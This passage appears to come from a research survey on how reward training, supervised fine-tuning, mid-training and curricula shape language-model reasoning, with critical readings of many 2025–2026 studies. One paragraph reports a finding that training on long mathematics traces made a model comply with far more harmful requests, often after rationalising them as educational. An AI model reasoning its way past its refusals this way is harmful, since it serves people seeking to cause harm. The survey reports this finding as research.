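To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same reward training, Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Long traces filled with placeholder text didn't help, so length alone did not explain the improvement. When the examples showed all four habits, reward training made the useful ones, backtracking and verification, more common, while the other two faded.

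Those examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical web pages. They selected pages that showed the four habits, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again improved about as much as Qwen during reward training. It improved little when the training text was rewritten in the same way from pages that lacked the habits. This is good evidence that the habits matter, at least for small models on a game that rewards trial and error, though other tasks may need different habits.

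Such continued pre-training is a form of mid-training, which Zhang and colleagues tested on their arithmetic stories. They divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reward training, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations. By their formula, reward training on one problem with six attempts uses as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens, so reward training is an inefficient way to teach something that examples could show. Giving 80% of the compute to mid-training produced the highest pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations. For problems of 15 to 20, it was better to give most of the compute to reward training and the rest to mid-training, a combination that beat reward training alone by 10.8 points. Mid-training seems to make correct attempts common enough for reward training to build on. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5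 points to pass@1 on the longest problems.

### Two measurements in place of one question

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reward training creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which pass@k estimates. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each component skill when told exactly what to do, and the weakest skill sets the score. The combinations suggest different kinds of training:

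- If both are high, reward training can make existing solutions more reliable.
- If the model has the skills but rarely produces a whole solution, it needs to learn to combine them. Reward training may manage this if some attempts succeed, and otherwise the model needs worked examples or easier problems first.
- If skills are missing too, the model should learn them from mid-training, fine-tuning or distillation.

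If a model often solves whole problems but seems to lack the skills they require, the test of those skills is probably wrong, or the model is using a shortcut.

Qu tested the scheme on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so F followed by G turns 12345 into 53451. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same reward training on sequences of two to four operations. Their pass@1 before and after reward training, in per cent, was:

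| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The two Qwen models could perform both operations perfectly but never produced a correct combination, so reward training had nothing to reinforce. Gemma also failed every test problem before reward training, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reward training to work. In the Qwen3 model that had seen 100 combinations, reward training raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make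 existing solutions reliable.

The second measurement is less convincing. Models that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations scored almost zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly inside some sequences and improved with reward training. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything full-solution support doesn't already predict. The timing of reward training may also matter. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues in which reward training on early pre-training checkpoints improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

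### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the evidence that reward training can create abilities comes from very small models on artificial tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about ten thousand times as many weights as Zhang and colleagues' model. Artificial tasks also involve only a few skills, usually with one correct way to combine them. A large model may have several ways to reach the same answer, so it probably fails completely on fewer problems and gives reward training more successes to reinforce.

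The amount of training differs almost as much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. A strategy that appears once in 100,000 attempts would usually be absent from a test of 256, but would appear about 53 times in 5.3 million. Gemma's six problems show that a few successes can be enough. A base model's failure in a few hundred attempts is therefore weak evidence that no attempt would succeed in a large training run.

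Reward training can't directly reinforce a solution the model never produces, although practice on other problems may make that solution more likely. This should hold at any scale because it follows from the update rule. Particular thresholds are much less likely to carry over to larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the pre-training data was about 100 million tokens of very simple problems. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 1% would be 300 billion, far more than most specialised subjects could supply. Nobody knows whether a large model needs the same share, the same number of tokens or much less of either.

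Yue and colleagues' evidence comes from real mathematics and code, but it has a similar limitation. Their models had at most 32 billion weights, and the longest run for which they give a length was 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The results are good evidence that short reward training on well-covered subjects mostly strengthens existing abilities, but they can't show the limits of much longer training on harder and less familiar problems.

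## Does imitation memorise while reward training generalises?

Many researchers believe that what a model learns from rewards carries over to unfamiliar problems better than what it learns by copying. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan for this belief. But SFT and reward training usually also differ in where the training text comes from, and SFT often uses much less of it. Experiments from 2026 that control for some of these differences find a much smaller gap in generalisation.

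### Where the slogan comes from

Chu and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion weights on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards with arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a king, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 works under the training rule. Under the test rule the same sum comes to 27, and the model has to find something like 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It turned by compass direction in training, and by left and right in the test. The scores under the changed rules, in per cent, were:

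| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (problems solved) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

SFT did a lot of damage, but the gain from reward training was modest, and the model still solved only 15% of the card problems under the new rule. The 1.3% score probably means that the fine-tuned model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Every training prompt contained the same rule, so the model could ignore it and still answer correctly. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which SFT with varied prompts and worked steps generalised even better than reward training. Chu and colleagues also needed SFT before reward training to teach the model the required answer format.

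Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves performance in other fields. They trained versions of a model with SFT and with reward training (GRPO), using the same set of about 47,000 problems. In SFT, the model copied correct reasoning traces from a larger model. In reward training, the only feedback was whether the model's own final answers were right. Both versions got better at mathematics, but the SFT version often got worse at other tasks, while the reward-trained version mostly kept or improved its other abilities.

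Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison on smaller models with the same problems. Some of their scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | Base model | After SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science (SciQ) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
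| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

These numbers fit the slogan, but some of them are suspicious. The common-sense questions have five options, so random guessing gets 20% right. A base model that gets 78.5% on school science should know enough to beat guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form, a problem that reward training partly fixed. A fall from 77.6 to 30.1 after one pass through some mathematics problems also seems too steep to be explained by lost knowledge.

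### What happens when SFT runs for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, their results were similar to those of Huan and colleagues. The AIME score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but scores in science and programming barely changed and instruction following got worse.

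After eight passes, the model had improved well beyond mathematics. It rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond and from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers repeated the run with three random seeds, and the average scores show a deep dip near the start:

| Passes through the data | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval (instructions) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
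|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 8 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

(The paper gives the base model 44.1 on GPQA-Diamond in its main results and 41.8 in its appendix.)

The answer lengths in the last column suggest why the scores dipped. A quarter of the way through the first pass, the model had learned to write long answers but not to finish them. Its average answer took up most of the 32,768 tokens allowed, so many answers must have been cut off. Later the answers became shorter and more accurate. A test during the dip would seem to prove that SFT destroys general ability, when the model is only partway through learning a new way of working.

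Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through about 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, using the same batch size and number of updates. The model trained on the repeated small set scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the one trained on the large set scored 46.8%. If SFT mainly memorised, the model trained on the repeated set should have scored lower. They saw clear signs of overfitting only when they doubled the learning rate, never lowered it and trained for 16 passes. The dip and recovery also appeared with traces about programming and in some other model families, though Gemma's path was more erratic.

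### Which traces carry over?

The same study compared four sets of about 20,000 examples. The results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent, were:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final write-up | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
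| The same problems with human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human solutions were short and often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at almost everything. Several earlier studies of whether SFT generalises used such data, so their results may reflect the data more than the method.

The most interesting result came from Countdown, the game of reaching a target number with arithmetic. The game involves almost no mathematics beyond the four operations, yet training on its traces nearly tripled the AIME score and helped with science and programming. All the model could have learned from them is a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back. This fits the finding by Gandhi and colleagues that such habits prepare a model for reward training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that depends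 more on knowledge, the mathematics write-ups helped more than the Countdown traces (69.1% against 65.4%). InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with much weaker mathematics, gained less than a point on both mathematics tests from the Countdown traces, which suggests that a way of working is not much use to a model that lacks the knowledge to apply it to.

Small models mainly copied the length of the traces. After eight passes through the mathematics traces, a model with 1.7 billion weights wrote about 28,000 tokens per GPQA question, three times as many as the 14-billion-weight model, and its GPQA score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote dozens of times that it would check them. Ren and colleagues compared how well the two models predicted the words of 11 training traces. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words like "therefore",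 "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of course. Their summary that the small model gained little or nothing on any test is too harsh, since its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

Training on mathematics also made the model less safe. Of 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% before the training, 53.7% after training on the long mathematics traces, and 23.3% after training on the write-ups alone. The model often began with a warning, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then answered it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces taught the model to persist past obstacles, and that it did the same with its own tendency to refuse. This is plausible, though the evidence is a correlation based on counting phrases. They also started from base models, before any instruction tuning, and didn't run the same test on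 a reward-trained model, so the increase in compliance may come from long reasoning in general and have little to do with imitation.

Ren and colleagues compared how capable models became under SFT and GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. The GRPO model scored 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, well below the SFT model. But it scored only 19.7% on AIME, so this was a weak reward-training run, and the SFT model had a strong teacher to copy. The researchers are therefore right not to conclude that SFT is better.

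### Giving SFT as much data as reward training

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reward training and SFT more fairly. In reward training, the model typically makes eight or more attempts at each problem, whereas in SFT it is typically given one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other fields, including science, planning and common sense. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

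For SFT, they took solutions from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The other was the reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. They then increased the amount of data in steps:

1. One correct solution for each problem that the source could solve, about 15,000 in all.
2. One correct solution for each problem solved during reward training, about 10,000.
3. As many correct solutions to each problem as reward training had produced, about 39,600.
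4. As many attempts as reward training had made, right or wrong, about 138,000.

The second set was smaller than the first but worked better outside mathematics, perhaps because it left out problems that were too hard for the model. The third brought SFT close to reward training, and the fourth closed the gap. The average scores for the smallest and largest amounts of data show how much the source mattered:

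| Source of the solutions | One per problem | As many as in reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The reward-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reward-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

About 70% of the attempts in the largest set had wrong answers. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade a sample, and one rated the reasoning mostly right in 82% of them, the other in 91%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with correct ones made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7). This agrees with earlier evidence that traces can be useful even when they end in a wrong answer.

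More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Three passes through the 39,600 correct solutions took nearly as much computation as one pass through the full set, but worked less well. This looks like the opposite of Ren and colleagues' result on repetition, and the traces may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues used long traces from another model, which take many passes to absorb. Hou and colleagues' best data was already close to what their model would write, so new examples helped more than repeated ones.

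For the same reason, the poor result with Qwen3-14B's solutions may be weak evidence about stronger teachers. Hou and colleagues trained for one pass at a low learning rate, the conditions in which Ren and colleagues found that foreign traces do worst.

### How far to trust the averages

SFT and reward training roughly tied in Hou and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that SFT can generalise better. The best SFT model led by 0.6 points, which is about the standard error of the difference. They picked the best of several mixtures using the same tests, and trained each model only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reward training scored 42.5.

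The tests themselves have a bigger problem. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10%. Three of the SFT models trained on one solution per problem scored around 1%, which is possible only if the scoring program can't find an answer in what they write. The base model scored 9.2%, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model with a different set-up.

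Across all 12 tests, the best SFT model with one solution per problem trailed reward training by 3.7 points, but without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, it trailed by only about 0.25. Much of the gap that the extra data was supposed to close may therefore have come from answer format. Since Hou and colleagues give only averages for the larger runs, we can't tell whether those models reasoned better or just formatted their answers better.

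The same doubt applies to reward training. Nearly 90% of its total gain across the 12 tests came from four of them: the two MMLU-Pro tests, a planning test and BIG-Bench Hard. The base model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. Reward training raised the average score on the other eight tests by less than 2 points. Practice in mathematics may have taught the model to reason about plans and puzzles, but the model may also have learned to finish with an answer that a program can read.

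### Why reward training changes a model less

Even with these doubts, reward training seems less likely than imitation to damage what a model could already do. The leading explanation is that reward training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a model uses method A on 60% of its attempts at a type of problem, B on 30% and C on 10%, and only B and C work. Reward training can make the model always right by dropping A and keeping B and C in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the measure used in on-policy distillation, is then 0.92. Copying a teacher who always uses C also makes the model always right, but the divergence is 2.30. The larger change is more likely to disturb other abilities that depend on the same weights.

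Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a small artificial task, models trained by SFT on data designed to minimise this distance forgot even less than models trained with rewards. If this holds more widely, the advantage comes from the data, and any method that uses such data can have it. Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since solutions from a closely related model worked better than those from a stronger, unrelated one.

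Forgetting also helps explain why studies disagree. Many start from an instruction-tuned model and measure what it loses, while Ren and colleagues started from base models and measured what they gain. Yu and colleagues describe work by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which performance on unfamiliar problems rose and then fell during SFT, the reverse of the pattern Ren and colleagues found. They suggest that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference.

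Shi and colleagues looked for the difference inside the models. They trained a separate network, a sparse crosscoder, to describe the activity in the middle layer of two models using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature they computed

share = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

where d is the pattern that the feature contributes to each model's activity, and the bars measure its size. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the tuned model uses it. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many above 0.8, most of them early on, while reward training produced few and kept changing which ones stood out. However, SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high. Larger updates may account for much of the difference.

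Shi and colleagues also tried to find the features responsible for transfer. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the reward-trained model on every task. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Switching them off made the reward-trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, and forcing them on made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because on questions selected this way the base model could only improve and the reward-trained model could only get worse. A base model that swaps a wrong answer to a four-option question for another option at random will be right a third of the time, and several of the gains are about that size. They report no test with randomly chosen features, which would settle whether these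 particular features are responsible.

Hou and colleagues propose a different cause, which is how well the training data covers rare methods. They had a language model label the techniques in each solution and found 138, from factoring to colouring arguments, most of them uncommon. One solution per problem from the reward-trained model covered 101 of these techniques, eight solutions per problem covered 132, and the attempts made during reward training covered 137. When they removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data, the resulting model used such methods less often on MMLU-Pro, and used them correctly in 40 answers instead of 108. This shows that the removal affected how the model solves problems, but they don't report how overall accuracy changed.

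They support the idea with a proof about a network with a single attention layer. If a problem has K possible methods, SFT generalises to those that make up at least 1/log K of the training solutions and does badly on those that make up less than 1/K. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Reward training learns all the methods equally well. That result seems to contradict the evidence that reward training loses rare solutions. However, the proof assumes that the model learns from the exact average reward, so it leaves out the sampling problem that Zhou blames for the loss.

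### What is left of the slogan

Imitation can do more than memorise. SFT on mathematics improves science and programming when the traces are long and correct, the model makes enough passes over them, and the base model is capable. Traces from a number game can produce some of the same gains. Reward training generalises only in a weak sense. It usually leaves a model's other abilities intact and often improves them, but part of the measured improvement probably comes from answer format. On the two tasks whose rules actually changed, reward training raised the share of card problems solved from 11.5% to 15% and the share of correct navigation steps from 80.8% to 91.8%.

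Even after these experiments, reward training keeps one advantage, which is that it can find good ways of reasoning. Imitation can pass them on, perhaps as well as reward training can instil them, but someone or something has to find them first. Hou and colleagues' best SFT data came almost entirely from a model that reward training had already produced, and Ren and colleagues' teacher, Qwen3-32B, had also been through reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have good reason to use both methods. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Limozin and colleagues, which found that some of the reported advantages of more elaborate combinations came from bugs in training software. Once the bugs were fixed, plain SFT followed by reward training did best. The SFT stage probably shouldn't aim for the highest possible score, because other work in the survey finds that earlier checkpoints give reward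 training a better start.

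## Do the order, difficulty and source of training problems matter?

Developers have to choose a model's training problems and decide when it sees them, whether they train it by imitation or by reward. Researchers call a rule for these choices a curriculum. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small neural network failed to learn an artificial grammar from a mixture of simple and complex sentences, but succeeded when it started with simple ones. Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors named this approach curriculum learning in 2009. The approach is appealing because people learn this way, but results have been inconsistent. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) cite a 2018 study in which the benefit depended heavily on how difficulty was measured, and a 2021 study in which no curriculum reliably beat random order.

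### Why reward training needs problems of the right difficulty

Difficulty matters especially in reward training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem unless its group of attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

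P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Success rate p | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 7.7% |
| Variance p(1 − p) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last row is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It measures how much a problem can teach in methods that only subtract the average reward. A correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p, so the average squared advantage is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which equals p(1 − p). For groups of two, the chance of a mixed group is twice the variance. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same total weight, so how much a problem can teach depends on how often its groups are mixed. With eight attempts, that chance falls more slowly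 than the variance as p moves away from 0.5.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing methods learn nothing from problems a model always fails or always solves. They add that people work hard to produce new problems of suitable difficulty as models improve. But the problems that most often produce both successes and failures in a group of attempts aren't necessarily the most useful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment at the edge of competence, the largest gains came from practice on problems the model solved only occasionally.

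Very hard problems are also difficult to distinguish from impossible ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* calculates that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about one in eleven groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures.

### Ways to schedule problems

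Most curricula follow one of four designs:

- A fixed order finishes each level of difficulty before starting the next.
- A shifting mixture draws from several levels at once and gradually favours the harder ones.
- Adaptive selection measures the model's current success rate and picks problems near a target, often 50%.
- A reverse curriculum shows the model most of a solution and has it complete the rest, then shows less and less.

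*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, by Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), compares the first three. Their main method, E2H, is a shifting mixture. With K levels of difficulty and T training steps, the version that worked best draws from level k at step t in proportion to

exp(−(x_t − (k − 1))² / 2σ²), where x_t = (t/T)^β (K − 1)

The position x_t moves from the easiest level to the hardest. β controls how soon x_t leaves the easy levels, and σ controls how widely the draws spread around it. With four levels, β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, 69% of problems at the start of training come from the easiest level. A tenth of the way through, that share is 4%, and by halfway 92% of problems come from the two hardest levels. A simpler version, based on a cosine curve, still draws equally from all four levels at the halfway point.

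The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on three kinds of task. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and longer plans count as harder. The others were the number game Countdown and MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores on the hard level of each, in per cent, were:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
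| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| All levels, in balanced proportions | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Strict easy-to-hard order | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Adaptive, near 50% success | 13.8 | 17.8 | 48.6 |
| Shifting mixture, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Shifting mixture, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Shifting mixture, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Shifting mixture, cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |

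On Blocksworld, including the easiest problems in training mattered more than the order of the problems. Before training, the model solved 4% of the trivial problems and none of the others. After training on the easy, medium and hard levels together, it still solved no hard problems. It learned to solve some of them only after the researchers added the trivial level, where it could earn its first rewards.

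The strict order worked badly there, apparently because the model forgot earlier levels. After training in that order, it solved only 46% of the trivial problems, compared with 98% after balanced sampling. On Countdown, however, strict order easily beat balanced sampling, and on MATH the schedule made little difference.

These results are weak evidence for any particular schedule. Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings for each task. The best setting for Blocksworld barely beat balanced sampling on Countdown, and the best setting for Countdown did much worse than balanced sampling on Blocksworld. The paper also gives two different scores on hard Blocksworld, 26.3 and 21.1, for what looks like the same balanced training. If separate runs differ by that much, a lead of 6.6 points could be mostly luck.

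The paper also proves that a curriculum can need fewer samples than direct training, but the proof assumes much of this advantage, because it takes as given that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage. In the paper's three-stage example, the first two stages together need 77% as many samples as the last one, so the curriculum needs fewer samples overall whenever m is above 1.77, and the example sets m at 1.8.

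### When order makes no difference

Mordig and colleagues tested whether the order of training problems helps models learn rules that also work on longer problems. They used two kinds of arithmetic story and a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They measured difficulty by the number of reasoning steps, quantities or characters. They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion weights, using both SFT and reward training, and tested them on harder problems than any in training.

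Researchers compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each, and found no consistent difference. For example, they trained a Llama model with a billion weights on stories of one to five steps and tested it on stories of at least eleven. It solved 3% of the test stories before reward training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after the easy-to-hard curriculum. The order also had little effect on the length of the models' answers.

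This is a cleaner test of order than E2H because Mordig and colleagues did not pick the best schedule for each task. It also covers a less demanding case, because the Llama model could already solve 39% of five-step stories, the hardest in that training set, and so could earn rewards at every level from the start. Where the model began with very low scores on the hardest training problems, random order still gave it plenty of easy ones to learn from. The researchers compared only final accuracy, so a curriculum might have reached the same level sooner. They also caution that order may matter more for larger models or with a different training budget.

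### A curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* has a more ambitious aim, which is to make a model solve problems that its base model can't. Training goes through three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
2. Fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher, all to problems that the model solves rarely or never.
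3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulty that includes the hardest problems but still leaves enough that the model can sometimes solve.

Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the curriculum raised the average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems on every attempt. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before.

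Pass@256 seldom rises this much after reward training, but it isn't clear that the curriculum caused the increase. The paper includes no run that combines the teacher's solutions with ordinary GRPO, and none that uses the curriculum without the teacher. The teacher was instructed to check its work halfway through each solution and to consider another approach, similar to the habits that Gandhi and colleagues found prepare a model for reward training. A few dozen such examples could explain much of the gain.

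The method is better described as repeatedly matching problems to the model's ability than as moving from easy to hard over the rounds. One model practised only on unsolved problems in the first round and on problems of every difficulty level in the third.

The scores are uncertain too. Two of the three test sets contain only 30 AIME problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward training had a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three sets. Another starting model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved none of AIME 2024 on the first attempt and only 15.2% of an easier set. These scores are implausibly low for such a model and suggest that many of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format.

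The three studies reach different conclusions but are compatible. Parashar et al. and Mordig et al. both compared schedules with a random mixture of the same problems. Order made little difference when the model could already earn rewards, but sometimes made a large difference when it started near zero. In the third study, which used a teacher, the curriculum had information that its baseline lacked, as well as up to 1.5 million sorting attempts per round. Its gain therefore doesn't contradict the finding that order alone has little effect.

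### Bringing hard problems within reach

Sorting existing problems by difficulty helps only if the easy ones prepare the model for the hard ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) points out that the easy problems in ordinary collections may not do this. Its method instead has a teacher model write easier variants of each hard programming problem. This improved results, but the gains levelled off because the teacher was limited.

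A reverse curriculum makes a problem easier by giving the model the first part of the solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 0.6% of the time, and only about 5% of groups of eight attempts include both successes and failures. If it is given the first eight steps, it succeeds 36% of the time, and 97% of groups include both. Once the model can finish reliably from there, developers can remove the eighth step, then the seventh, and so on until it starts from the beginning.

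*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) applies this to 147 problems that a model with 1.7 billion weights had failed in 64 attempts. Under ordinary GRPO, nearly all of them provided no learning signal at any point in training. The reverse curriculum puts most of a teacher's solution in the prompt as a hint and gradually withdraws it over training, while the model always writes its own complete solution. The method is limited to problems that already have a solution to use as a hint.

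Two other methods break problems into parts. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use no stronger teacher and instead train a model to split problems into sub-questions. They reward this model when at least one of several attempts using its sub-questions succeeds. A second model, the reasoner, gets the sub-questions on problems that it usually fails. It then trains on its successful attempts, with the sub-questions removed from the prompt, much as STaR removed its hints. Specific sub-questions improved pass@1 more, while abstract ones improved pass@k more, perhaps because a vague hint leaves room for more approaches.

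*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts from 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed to solve in eight attempts each. Teacher models propose easier sub-problems and solve them. The method keeps a set of sub-problems only if showing them to a student model, with their solutions, makes it more accurate on the original problem. It then generates new practice problems from the sets it kept.

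Answers to hard problems are also expensive. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model on 2,000 fairly easy problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without. After reward training on the easy problems, the model attempts each hard one several times. If all its attempts agree, their answer becomes the label. If they nearly agree, the model reconsiders and chooses one answer. The remaining problems wait for a later round. Over three rounds, a small model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 32.6 to 40.3. The method depends on agreement being a good sign of correctness, which becomes less certain as the problems get harder.

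### Problems that a model sets itself

A model could also write its own practice problems. Usually, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them in a loop. Both are often the same model with different prompts. The loop needs a way to check the answers and a reward that makes the proposer write useful problems.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a programming language to check the answers:

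1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, after seeing some earlier examples that it should not repeat.
2. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and records the output.
3. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits given inputs and outputs.
4. Python checks the solver's answer, and an update trains both roles.

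The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. This favours fairly hard problems, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver has a true success rate of p and makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, the reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. More attempts would move this rate closer to zero.

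A version of Qwen2.5-7B already specialised in code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, though its practice problems included no mathematics. Larger models gained more. The average over both fields rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, about 10 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

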